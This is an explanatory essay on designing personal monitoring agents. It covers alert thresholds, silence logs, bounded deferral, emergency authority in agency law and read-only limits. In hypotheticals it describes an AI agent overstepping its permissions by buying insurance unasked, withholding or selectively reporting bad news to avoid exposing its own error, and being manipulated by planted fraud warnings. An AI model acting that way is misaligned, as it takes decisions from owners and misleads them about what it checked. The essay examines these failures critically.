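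Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (an SLO, or service level objective, is a target like this one) recommends paging on the burn rate, which is how fast the service is using its allowance compared with the pace that would last exactly the whole month. Google suggests a page when a service uses 2% of the allowance in an hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so with steady traffic

burn rate = 0.02 × 720 = 14.4,

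and the error rate that triggers the page is 14.4 × 0.1% = 1.44%. At that pace the allowance would be gone in 50 hours. Using 5% in six hours, which takes an error rate of 0.6%, also justifies a page. Using 10% in three days only justifies a ticket, since there is time to deal with it during working hours.

A one-hour average changes slowly. If 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the average passes 1.44% after about six minutes, and the alert keeps firing for most of an hour after the service recovers. A five-minute average would clear within five minutes, but a brief problem can trigger the alert, such as five minutes of 2% errors, which use only about 0.2% of the allowance.

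Google therefore pages an engineer only when both averages are above the limit. The long-window average shows that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short-window average shows that it is still happening. A monitoring agent can apply the same idea without calculating averages. Just before it calls the owner about the invoice, it should check that the payment is still scheduled, because the owner may have cancelled it at midnight.

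### One problem, one page

One fault can set off many rules. A service that uses 10% of its allowance in five minutes has also passed the one-hour and six-hour limits, so the engineer gets three notifications unless the software holds two back. Google's *Being On-Call* recommends grouping related alerts, silencing duplicates during an incident and adjusting noisy rules until each incident produces about one alert. One alert is enough if somebody answers it, but it can feel wrong to the people involved. Rabenstein (2016), in slides for an engineering conference, recalls an outage at the music service SoundCloud when a single page fired. In its review of the outage, the company complained that "more pages should have fired".

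Engineers can also suppress downstream alerts, which report the effects of a cause they already know about. If they have deliberately moved traffic away from a data centre, nobody needs a page about its slow responses. Google has had only limited success with more elaborate rules of this sort and keeps them mostly for very stable parts of its systems. Such a rule would also be risky for a monitoring agent. If the agent learned that two banks had merged and stopped reporting the new account numbers that followed, it would also fail to report a forged one sent that week.

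Grouping alerts can also destroy information. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool combined each attacker's scans into one alert and left out the list of targeted machines. When Yang and colleagues restored the list from separate connection records, the number of known targets rose from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those records after two years. An agent that sends one message about 30 suppliers should keep the 30 account numbers where the owner can find them.

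These practices help only if someone answers the page. An on-call engineer acknowledges a page, which shows that someone has taken charge. In many Google teams, a page the first engineer misses goes to a second. The teams agree on response times beforehand, typically five minutes for the most urgent services and 30 minutes for others. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* explains that one engineer handles the pages on each shift, partly to avoid the bystander effect, the same confusion the Swedish emergency staff described.

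Google also limits engineers to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because finding the cause of an incident, fixing the problem and writing it up takes about six hours on average.

### What security teams' alerts contain

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. The supercomputing centre's team had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Even on the day with the fewest alerts, nine people working eight hours each would have had about 11 seconds per alert. From 2020, software blocked some attackers automatically, but people can't have examined more than a small part of the remaining alerts.

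Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger (a correct detection with an innocent explanation) | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts in the first row came from three attacks, and one break-in accounted for 1,101 of them. In another attack, someone used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, which set off one alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The team still caught it because they had written a specific rule after an earlier case of the same kind.

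Despite this volume, the network alerts missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of the four, and the team learned of the rest through other channels. These figures are a poor guide to rates elsewhere because they come from one research centre with an unusually open network and leave out alerts from the software on individual computers.

Many of the benign triggers came from the centre's own people. The most persistent apparent attacker in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. A personal agent will presumably have the same trouble with its owner, who may have made a spoken agreement with a supplier and not written it down.

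Security teams usually deal with a noisy rule by adding an exception. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) tracked nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they removed them, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. They kept exceptions just as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular method of attack. Of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64% would also let an attacker evade the rule by choosing the right filename.

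The collection shows what its maintainers published, which may differ from what each security team runs. Still, exceptions seem to accumulate in general, because adding one takes a minute and brings immediate relief from alerts, while removing one requires finding out why it was added. An owner's instruction to ignore a supplier is the same kind of exception, so it needs an expiry date.

Security teams can cut noise without leaving a permanent blind spot. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules cause significantly more work if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones.

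### What AI triage has changed

In triage, someone takes a first look at an alert and either closes it or passes it on. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without it. Those with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious mail. About four-fifths of the gain came from hiding emails the agent judged harmless, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

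Bono also deliberately included some wrong verdicts from the agent. When the agent called a malicious email harmless and gave a plausible reason, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who had no agent. Wrongly calling a harmless email malicious made no significant difference. So a mistaken explanation can mislead professionals, at least when it gives them a reason to stop investigating.

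Bono concludes that people add little by rechecking the emails the agent marked harmless, and that the product is right to hide them. I think his results suggest otherwise, because analysts who hadn't seen the agent's verdict caught 83% of the harmful emails it had marked harmless. A firm could have someone check a sample of the hidden emails without showing them the agent's verdicts, which would take little work and find many of its misses.

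The alerts that people never see matter because agents can be poor at deciding that nothing is wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before dismissing each alert or passing it on. Across five common ways of organising their reasoning, they missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

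Empty searches were a large part of the problem. One of the five designs dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30% when at least one search returned a record. An empty search may just mean the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking the agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

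Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that needs more evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier designs did. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides or sends the case back for more searching. The system can close an alert only if it has found positive evidence of an innocent cause or searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, while the earlier designs passed on 8.5% to 14%.

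That is a large improvement, but Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do less well on new ones. About 18% of the test alerts came from the attack, and nearly all of those concerned its early scanning stage. By my calculation, the system wrongly passed on about 1% of the harmless alerts. At 24,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, that would mean more than 250 needless escalations. The main tests used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and current models would probably do better under any of the designs. But a small open model did almost as well as GPT-4.1 in the new system, which suggests that the rules for closing an alert matter a good deal whichever model is used.

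There is less evidence from real workplaces. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small group had tested their systems in working security centres. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which lasted 14 months at a university. The agent could look up information but not change anything, and a person closed every ticket. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they used it, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. That estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long the work took by hand, and only experienced volunteers used the agent. The paper attributes the uptake mainly to how easily analysts could check the evidence, which the agent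 presented as they would have themselves.

The 25 security workers interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that as AI took over more of the sorting, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks they would miss by relying on the AI too much.

### An owner is not on call

A personal agent can copy much of this, including the split between page, ticket and log, and the higher standard of evidence for dismissal. But it usually lacks the agreed target and the named person on call that the engineers depend on.

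The 99.9% target sets how many failures are tolerable, but no owner has a number like that for forged invoices. The calculation also needs many events. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour, for which the same target allows only seven failures a month. When requests are rare, valuable and impossible to retry, Google says, an alert about a failure comes too late. One remedy it suggests is to change the service so that a single failure does less harm. The firm could have its bank delay the first payment to any new account by a day, which might protect the firm better than a cleverer agent.

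Some engineering habits would do damage if applied to a monitoring AI. For example, Google suggests that teams consider removing alert rules they use less than about once a quarter. But a fraud alert may not fire for years, and it is probably the one the owner most wants to keep.

The on-call engineer has agreed to be woken, gets money or time off for it, and hands the duty to a colleague when the shift ends. Google estimates that one site needs at least eight engineers to cover every hour this way. The owner of a small firm is always responsible but has no set on-call shifts. If an engineer doesn't acknowledge a page, the software tries the next person, but if the owner doesn't pick up at 2 a.m., the agent may have nobody else to call. The owner can name a business partner as a backup, to be phoned after 30 minutes without an answer. The partner would still have three and a half hours to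 stop the payment, provided that they have agreed to take such calls and the bank will accept their instructions.

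## Staying silent, waiting and reporting later

A small firm has no on-call shifts to handle alerts, so a monitoring agent has to stay silent most of the time. But the owner can learn very little from silence. If the agent hasn't called, it may have seen nothing unusual, judged the new bank details trivial, decided to wait for more evidence, or stopped working. The owner could overrule the agent if they knew it had dismissed the new details, and would go back to checking payments by hand if they knew it had stopped working.

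Software settings can make these silences even harder to tell apart. OpenClaw normally discards the agent's "nothing needs attention" reply, so a check that found nothing looks the same as one that never ran. The agent skips checks outside the owner's chosen hours, while other work occupies the queue, when no listed task is due, and when the checklist is empty. The owner also sees nothing when an alert has no delivery channel.

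### Signs of life

Before the North American blackout of August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed without warning. The Register (2004) described how the operators missed the loss of three high-voltage lines and trusted their systems so much that they discounted phone calls about worsening conditions on the grid. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report on the outage, found that FirstEnergy did not regularly check whether its alarm software was working. Its computer staff didn't know about the failure for at least 40 minutes and did not effectively tell the operators that the alarms were gone.

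The usual remedy is a heartbeat signal, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. (In OpenClaw, "heartbeat" instead means the timer that wakes the agent.) A frozen agent can't report its own failure, so a separate program has to check for the signal and raise the alarm when it doesn't arrive. Sending the signals to the owner would work badly. OpenClaw can deliver every "nothing needs attention" reply, but a check every half hour would produce 48 messages a day, and few people would notice if one were missing.

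The signal also has to show that the monitoring works, not just that the agent ran. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a guide to the company's Hermes agent, warns that its count of scheduled runs does not prove that the model responded or that a message was sent. An agent whose mail login has expired could run on schedule all week, find no new mail and report that all is well. A more useful signal would include the time of the newest email the agent has read and of the last message it delivered. Better still, a separate program could send the agent a harmless test email each day and check that the resulting alert arrives.

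### A record of what the agent withheld

An agent in perfect working order can still be wrong to stay silent, and nobody can check its judgment unless it keeps a record. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, argue that developers should log the messages an agent considered and withheld as well as those it showed. They work at Google Labs, and they write about agents that help programmers. Their ideal agent has four options:

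- notify, when something has changed that the programmer should know about;
- question, when the agent needs to know what the programmer intends;
- draft, when the work is clear enough to prepare for approval;
- stay silent, when the matter is minor or the moment is bad.

Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus*, an essay based on the paper, calls for treating silence "as an explicit decision". This means the agent selects silence and the software records that choice, whereas an agent without this option produces no output.

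Bui and Evangelopoulos looked for an option to stay silent in the public documentation of five coding agents: Cursor Background Agents, Cursor Automations, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines. None of the five documented one, or a meaningful way to calculate how disruptive an interruption would be. The only system in the audit that clearly offered silence as a choice was a reference design from the software company LangChain, which is a model for developers to copy. The audit dates from May 2026, covers only coding tools and can't rule out features that the companies never described. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, lets the model return an explicit "notify: false".

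The four options don't distinguish a matter the agent has dismissed from one it means to raise later, since "stay silent" covers both. An owner reading the record would want to know which it was, so a useful entry includes what the agent noticed, why it said nothing, and when, if ever, it will look again.

A record of withheld alerts doesn't need regular readers to be useful. It probably won't have them, just as teams learn to ignore alerts that go to a mailing list. But if the $20,000 goes missing, an entry about the invoice shows that the agent saw it and misjudged it, while the absence of an entry suggests that the agent never saw it, and those faults need different fixes. Someone could also check ten entries a month to see whether the threshold for alerting is too high. The agent should record only matters it seriously considered raising, since an entry for every newsletter would make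 the others hard to find.

The record can also reveal too much. Bui and Evangelopoulos would let the team see the technical evidence but not a programmer's habits of dismissing messages. The building firm's agent has a similar problem if the manager can read its notes. A note that it told only the estimator about her mistake would reveal the mistake to the manager too.

### Waiting for evidence

A first sign of trouble is often too weak to justify an interruption, and it may get stronger or disappear within days. Bui and Evangelopoulos imagine a payment provider announcing that it will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. At first their agent stays silent, because the programmer is dealing with an unrelated fault and no tests are failing. Later the programmer starts work on code that touches the checkout, automated tests begin to show warnings, and colleagues agree to switch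 to the new version that week. The agent then speaks up and can point to the exact code that will break.

But if nobody touches the checkout code, the stronger evidence never arrives, the agent never speaks, and on the fourteenth day customers can't pay. An agent that decides to wait should therefore also set a deadline for speaking, whatever evidence it has by then.

*Time and Space* (2026), a design for the memory of personal agents, includes a rule of this kind. The agent alerts someone only within a set period before the deadline, only while the matter is still open, and only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. The paper warns that an agent that waits for complete evidence may never send its reminder. For the invoice, the period has to be long enough for the owner to wake up, check the account numbers and stop the payment, and for the agent to try the business partner if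 the owner doesn't answer.

Is it worth waiting from 2 a.m. until 5 a.m. before calling? Suppose the delay lowers the share of the loss that a call averts from 60% to 40%, because there is less time to reach anyone. If the chance of forgery is 0.2%, the delay costs

0.002 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $8.

Waiting can save at most the $10 cost of the call, and only if evidence arrives in the meantime that the invoice is genuine. So waiting is better only if the chance of getting that evidence is above 80%. If the chance of forgery is 1%, the delay costs $40, which is more than waiting could save. Little evidence is likely to arrive while the supplier's office is closed. The agent can search old emails for an announcement of the change at 2 a.m., without waiting.

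A morning summary delays the report even longer. In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, a survey of AI systems that listen in on people's work and conversations, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) note that reviewing events afterwards gives an agent the full context but rules out time-sensitive help. By 9 a.m. the supplier may have confirmed that it never changed banks, and the agent could explain what happened, but the payment would have left three hours earlier.

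Sometimes the agent should wait because people are already dealing with the problem. *ProACT* (2026), a paper on agents in group conversations, counts speaking as an unwanted interruption when the group is making progress or repairing a misunderstanding by itself. If the estimator has the quote open and is correcting the figure, the agent can check again in ten minutes.

### Waiting for a better moment

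Even when an agent has all the evidence it needs, it should sometimes wait until the person is less busy. Interruptions generally do more harm in the middle of a task than at a natural break, such as just after someone finishes a piece of work.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues tested this over five days with 15 professional programmers, whose software offered unrequested advice at three points in their work (*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, 2026).

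| When the offer came | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After saving a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After giving the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After rejecting an edit the AI had made | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Timing can't explain the whole gap, because the advice differed too. Someone who has just turned down the AI's edit may not want another suggestion from it at any time. Still, timing also mattered in an earlier study, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), where interventions at task boundaries were the most effective. Programmers engaged with 53% of the 398 unrequested interventions, found 12% disruptive and ignored or missed the rest.

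During office hours, the wait for a free moment can be very short. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined 4,803 busy periods among 113 Microsoft employees. The periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. The researchers also examined a week of email for two people. Holding each message for up to four minutes, until the person was free, would have cut alerts at busy times from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. The employees wrote their own rules for what counted as busy, based on things like the program in use and whether anyone was talking nearby, so these figures don't cover longer absences such as sleep.

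This method is called bounded deferral. The agent waits until the person is free or until a maximum delay has passed, whichever comes first. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long the maximum should be. Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy person, *λ* the chance per minute that they become free, and *f*(*t*) the loss from delivering the message *t* minutes late. Waiting a little longer lowers the expected cost as long as

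*f* ′(*t*) < *λc*,

where *f* ′(*t*) is the extra loss from one more minute's delay. If an interruption costs $10 and the person has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming free in any given minute, the agent should keep waiting while each minute costs less than 50 cents. Depending on how the loss grows, the best policy is to alert at once, to wait until a set time, or to wait for as long as the person is busy. When the loss is small at first and then rises steeply, the agent should usually speak before the rise.

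An owner who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. has almost no chance of becoming free between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., so *λ* is close to zero. Even a small harm from delay then outweighs the benefit of waiting, and the agent should call straight away. Deferral helps only if the message will still be useful when the owner is free. Here, an agent that waited would deliver it at 7 a.m., an hour after the payment.

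### When passengers want the car to speak

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested two versions of a talking agent with 41 people, who wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. Each person rode with both versions. One announced every event immediately. The other followed rules that the researchers had fixed beforehand, and either spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or said nothing.

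After each event, the passengers rated the agent from 1 to 7. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the agent that always spoke and the second is for the selective one.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective agent | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Phone, with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.1 / 6.1 | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone, with breaks | Spoke later | 4.2 / 5.2 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
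| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Spoke later | 4.1 / 5.0 | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.7 / 5.2 | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.4 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.7 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |

Averaged over all six events, the selective agent scored higher for appropriateness (5.09 against 4.50) and much lower for interruption (2.14 against 3.71). Trust was the same. It scored lower for usefulness (3.71 against 4.51), nearly all because of the events where it stayed silent. When it delayed its message, passengers felt less interrupted and found the information about as useful.

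Silence clearly seemed more appropriate only for the mild slowdown. Passengers watching the road could see the pedestrian themselves but still rated the announcement as fairly useful. Several explained that it let them know the car had detected the pedestrian. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People who distrusted driverless cars beforehand also tended to think less of the selective agent. They had a point, since a passenger who hears nothing can't tell whether the agent chose to stay silent or failed to detect the event.

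These differences should be interpreted cautiously. For the emergency vehicle, both agents said the same words at the same moment, but passengers rated the selective agent about half a point more interrupting. A voice may stand out more when it is usually quiet, or the ratings may be noisy. The passengers were all between 19 and 30, nobody was in danger, and no delay lasted longer than 20 seconds. After each set of rides, passengers described the selective agent as less disruptive, but they were not clearly more satisfied with it.

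Office workers also seem to value knowing that nothing has happened. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off their email notifications for a week. Some then checked their email less often, but others checked it more. An owner who hears nothing from an agent for a month may start checking the payments by hand. A line in the weekly summary such as "checked 212 payments, last one today at 8:40" would reassure the owner and take very little attention to read.

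### When silence is a wrong

When an agent stays silent, the owner often only misses out on a benefit. If an agent that arranges meetings doesn't mention a cheaper phone contract, the owner is no worse off than before installing the agent.

Silence is different when the owner relies on hearing from the agent. FirstEnergy's operators made no other arrangements to watch the grid because they didn't know the alarms had failed. Similarly, an owner who used to compare account numbers every Friday may stop because the agent now does it. If the agent then loses access to the mailbox and doesn't tell the owner, the firm is less safe than it was without an agent. The agent's duty to inform is therefore strongest when there is something it can't monitor.

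An agent that says it is watching invites the owner to rely on its silence, and the more it claims to watch, the more the owner will read into that silence. If it says "I'll tell you if a supplier's bank details change", the owner still has to look out for invoices paid twice. "I'll keep an eye on your payments" suggests the agent will catch those too, so an agent that can't detect double payments shouldn't say it. An agent that examined the forged invoice carefully and was fooled has made a mistake, but it hasn't misled the owner about what it checks. If a company advertises round-the-clock protection and ships the agent with alerts switched off, the company is responsible for misleading the owner.

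An agent can also withhold bad news to avoid friction. Suppose it told the owner on Monday that the new bank details looked fine, but on Wednesday it finds evidence that they were forged, and correcting itself would expose its earlier error. Or suppose the owner replied angrily to its last two alerts. The news is just as useful to the owner in both cases. The owner's likely annoyance is a good reason to choose a different hour or a quieter channel, but rarely a reason to drop the matter, unless the owner has asked not to hear about it.

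Reporting selectively can be worse than reporting nothing. If a morning summary lists a dozen routine payments but omits the one the agent doubted, the owner will reasonably assume the list is complete. An agent that isn't sure enough to call a payment fraudulent can still write that it couldn't verify one payment.

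## Acting without being asked

When an agent reports that it couldn't verify a payment, the owner still decides what to do. If the agent holds the payment instead, it makes that decision for the owner.

Overreach is action beyond what the standing mandate permits, even if it is well meant or turns out well. This definition can seem unfair when an unauthorised act saves the owner money.

Suppose an agent may read a firm's mail and draft replies, but nobody has allowed it to buy anything. It notices that the firm's fire insurance ends at midnight and renews it for $900 with a card saved in the browser. A week later the warehouse burns down. The owner will be glad to have the insurance, but the agent still overreached. It didn't know there would be a fire, or whether the owner had already bought a better policy or needed the $900 for wages. If the fire made the purchase acceptable, the same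 decision would be right in one firm and wrong in another, depending only on luck. An agent can't follow a rule that depends on how things turn out, but it can check its permissions before it acts.

Suppose another owner has told her agent to hold any payment to a new account until she confirms it. The agent holds one, and the supplier, who turns out to be genuine, cancels a $5,000 delivery. The hold did harm, but the agent didn't overreach. This owner should probably change her instruction, perhaps by exempting small sums or naming someone who can confirm faster. Better instructions about insurance won't fix the first owner's agent, which spends money without permission.

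An agent may also have access without permission, such as a password to a bank account that the owner hasn't allowed it to use. But an owner who asks an agent to pay the suppliers has plainly allowed it to log in to the bank, even without saying so. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent's authority includes acts necessary or incidental to what the principal wants done, as the agent reasonably understands it. Holding a suspicious payment might be incidental to "manage our payments", but it is hard to see how it could be incidental to "tell me if anything looks odd".

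### The argument for stepping in

The case for acting without permission has five premises:

1. Serious harm to the owner is likely.
2. It will happen soon.
3. No alert will reach anyone in time.
4. The agent can prevent the harm cheaply.
5. The owner would approve.

Doing nothing seems hard to justify if all five are true, but an agent has to judge each of them alone, and each is easier to get wrong than it looks.

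An agent is most likely to act when it estimates the danger to be highest, and its highest estimates are disproportionately likely to be overestimates. Someone may also have planted the evidence. A fraudster who knows that an agent freezes payments in an emergency could send it a fake fraud warning about a genuine supplier. Under a general rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text without authority should not sway how a model interprets its rules, even if the text says that thousands of people will die otherwise.

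A deadline justifies only the actions that can't wait. Because the invoice payment leaves at 6 a.m., the AI has a reason to keep the money in the account until somebody wakes up, but not to cancel the supplier's contract or change the supplier's details in the firm's records, since both can wait until the office opens.

An owner who misses one call may still be reachable. The agent can call again, send a text and try the business partner. Owners are predictably asleep at night, so the agent or its developer could have asked weeks earlier what to do then.

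The cost of prevention may fall on people the agent can't see, such as a genuine supplier waiting for its money.

An owner who learns at breakfast that the invoice was forged will approve of the agent having held the payment, but nobody knew it was forged at 2 a.m., when the agent had to decide. The owner may also welcome one intervention without wanting the agent to intervene regularly, just as someone may be grateful to a neighbour who broke in to put out a fire but still not give him a key. An agent that repeatedly acts on predicted approval will probably be wrong at least once, even if each prediction is good. If it acts on 20 independent predictions in a year, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 64%.

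Another problem with the argument is that the agent would need to act without permission only in emergencies nobody can foresee, and nobody has tested its judgment on anything like them. If people can foresee an emergency, the owner can decide beforehand what the agent may do.

An agent may sometimes be justified in acting without explicit permission. Suppose an agent runs the heating in an empty holiday home and can also close the water valve, though nobody has mentioned the valve. A pipe bursts while the owner is on a ten-hour flight. Closing the valve takes a second, and reopening it restores the water supply. The agent should probably close it, because almost no owner would want the house to flood, and closing the valve is arguably incidental to looking after the heating. But if the owner had said "never touch the water", perhaps because the sprinklers depend on it, the agent should leave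 the valve open and keep calling.

### Emergencies and unrequested help in law

American and English law both give human agents some extra authority in an emergency. Under the American Law Institute's older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), agents may do what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the principal. This applies only if the situation is unforeseen, the instructions do not cover it, and contacting the principal is not practicable. The authority covers only interests that the principal has entrusted to the agent.

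English courts developed a similar doctrine, agency of necessity, largely in disputes over other people's goods. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody collected a horse from a station, so the railway put it in a stable, and the court made the owner pay the bill. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes, and the railway sold them locally when some began to rot. The railway lost because it could have asked the owner first. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), a London firm was keeping furs for a customer in Bucharest and sold them after the First World War cut him off. The firm also lost, partly because the furs would not have spoiled in storage.

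The invoice agent does poorly on these tests. Forged bank details are a well-known fraud, so the situation was foreseeable. If the owner deliberately gave the agent read access only, the instructions arguably cover it. An owner with a phone by the bed is about as easy to reach as the owner of the tomatoes, but one who has missed four calls is harder to reach.

Civil-law countries such as Germany and France go further and protect a stranger who steps in. The doctrine, negotiorum gestio (Latin for "management of affairs"), comes from Roman law. A typical case is a neighbour who hires a roofer after a storm while the owner is abroad. The Civil Code of Louisiana, whose private law has French and Spanish roots, applies the doctrine when the helper acts without authority, to protect the owner's interests, and in the reasonable belief that the owner would approve if they knew the circumstances.

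By starting to help, the helper takes on duties. Under the German Civil Code, the helper must:

- manage the matter as the owner's interests require, with regard to the owner's actual or presumed wishes;
- tell the owner as soon as practicable;
- wait for the owner's decision, unless waiting is dangerous;
- account for what they did and hand over anything they obtained.

Under the French Civil Code, the neighbour must also carry on until the owner can take over, and so can't strip off the broken tiles and then abandon the repair.

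In return, the owner reimburses reasonable expenses, even if the help failed. The Roman jurist Ulpian gave the example of someone who props up a building that later burns down. Like the definition of overreach, this rule doesn't depend on the outcome. Under German law, a helper who should have realised that the owner didn't want the help must pay for any resulting damage, even if the work was careful. Someone who acts to avert an imminent danger is liable only for intent or gross negligence.

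This doctrine fits AI agents badly, and not only because software can't be a party to a lawsuit. A neighbour who misjudges the owner's wishes may have to pay, so the neighbour has a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no money to lose, so the owner or the company that supplied the agent bears the cost. Unlike the neighbour, a monitoring agent also has instructions, and their limits are evidence of what the owner wants. If the owner left unticked a box that would have let the agent hold payments, the agent can't easily presume that the owner would approve of a hold.

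A monitoring AI can also make the same mistake for many owners at once. A person might rescue a neighbour's roof once in a lifetime, and a court can examine that decision afterwards, whereas one model may monitor payments for 50,000 firms. If it mistakes a bank merger for fraud, it could hold thousands of genuine payments in one night, before any owner has seen the first notice.

The duties suit an AI agent better than the permission does. Whenever an owner has authorised an emergency action, the agent should give notice at once, wait for a decision if it safely can, and continue until the matter is resolved. This requires the agent to save a note about any hold it places, because otherwise it may resume half an hour later with no record of the hold.

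### The Model Spec's rules on side effects

OpenAI's rule in the 2025 Spec is stricter than the law because a model may not leave its agreed scope even in the user's interest. Within that scope, OpenAI wants each action to be proportionate to its objective and to have as few side effects as possible, especially irreversible ones. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending email, deleting files, widening access to data and handing work to another agent. It also wants to avoid bad surprises, which it defines as lasting negative results that the user may not have meant to allow.

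Permission alone is not enough. When a user asks a model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotions, the model has permission to do both. OpenAI still wants it to show the user the list of newsletters first and, for the promotions, to suggest archiving them instead so that the user can recover them.

OpenAI prefers actions the model can undo itself to those the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, the model should consider backing up the current state or doing a trial run. It should also record what it did and how to reverse it, partly in case someone shuts it down halfway through.

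For the forged invoice, a proportionate action would hold that payment and leave the rest of the account alone. To document the action, the agent would leave the owner a note with the reason, the time and the steps to release the money. The rules also cover some actions that look harmless, such as looking something up online. If the agent pastes the account numbers into an unfamiliar fraud-checking website, it gives the firm's bank details to a stranger. For this reason, OpenAI counts a web request that contains sensitive data as a side effect.

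OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. This rule suits a monitoring agent less well. A chatbot that does nothing usually leaves the world as it was, but if a monitoring agent does nothing about a payment scheduled for 2 a.m., the money leaves the account. This is a reason to give the agent clear instructions for such cases. Holding the payment still isn't equivalent to letting it go out, because the owner scheduled it and nobody authorised the agent to hold it.

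### Read-only research in OpenAI's dots

OpenAI strictly separates looking from acting in dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing dots*, lists access permissions and the review of actions among the ways users can stay in control. Each dot has its own cloud computer and works across the apps its user connects. When the user isn't working with it, the dot looks for ways to help by reading those apps with read-only tools. Reynar (2026) notes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that OpenAI calls this proactive research. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that the dot can also run scheduled checks between conversations.

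Different rules apply when a dot is about to act. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own. They can also set preferences through Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Keverenge reported at the launch that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

OpenAI's chosen examples show the intended division of work, in which the dot notices what needs doing and does most of it unasked, and the user makes the decision. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, a dot notices that a television its user bought recently is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once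 the user agrees.

A read-only limit makes mistakes less harmful. If a dot wrongly concludes during its research that an invoice is forged, the user loses a few minutes reading about it and the supplier still gets paid. The limit also protects against malicious email, because a message that fools the dot can't make it send money through a tool that can only read. Unlike a written rule, the limit works even if the model has misunderstood what its user wants.

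Research can still do harm under this limit. A dot that reads everything may tell its user things about colleagues that they never meant to share, and a misleading summary can lead a person to approve the wrong action. The boundary may also become harder to see as the agents gain access. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. The same release gave more American users Wallet, a feature that completes purchases in ChatGPT with their approval.

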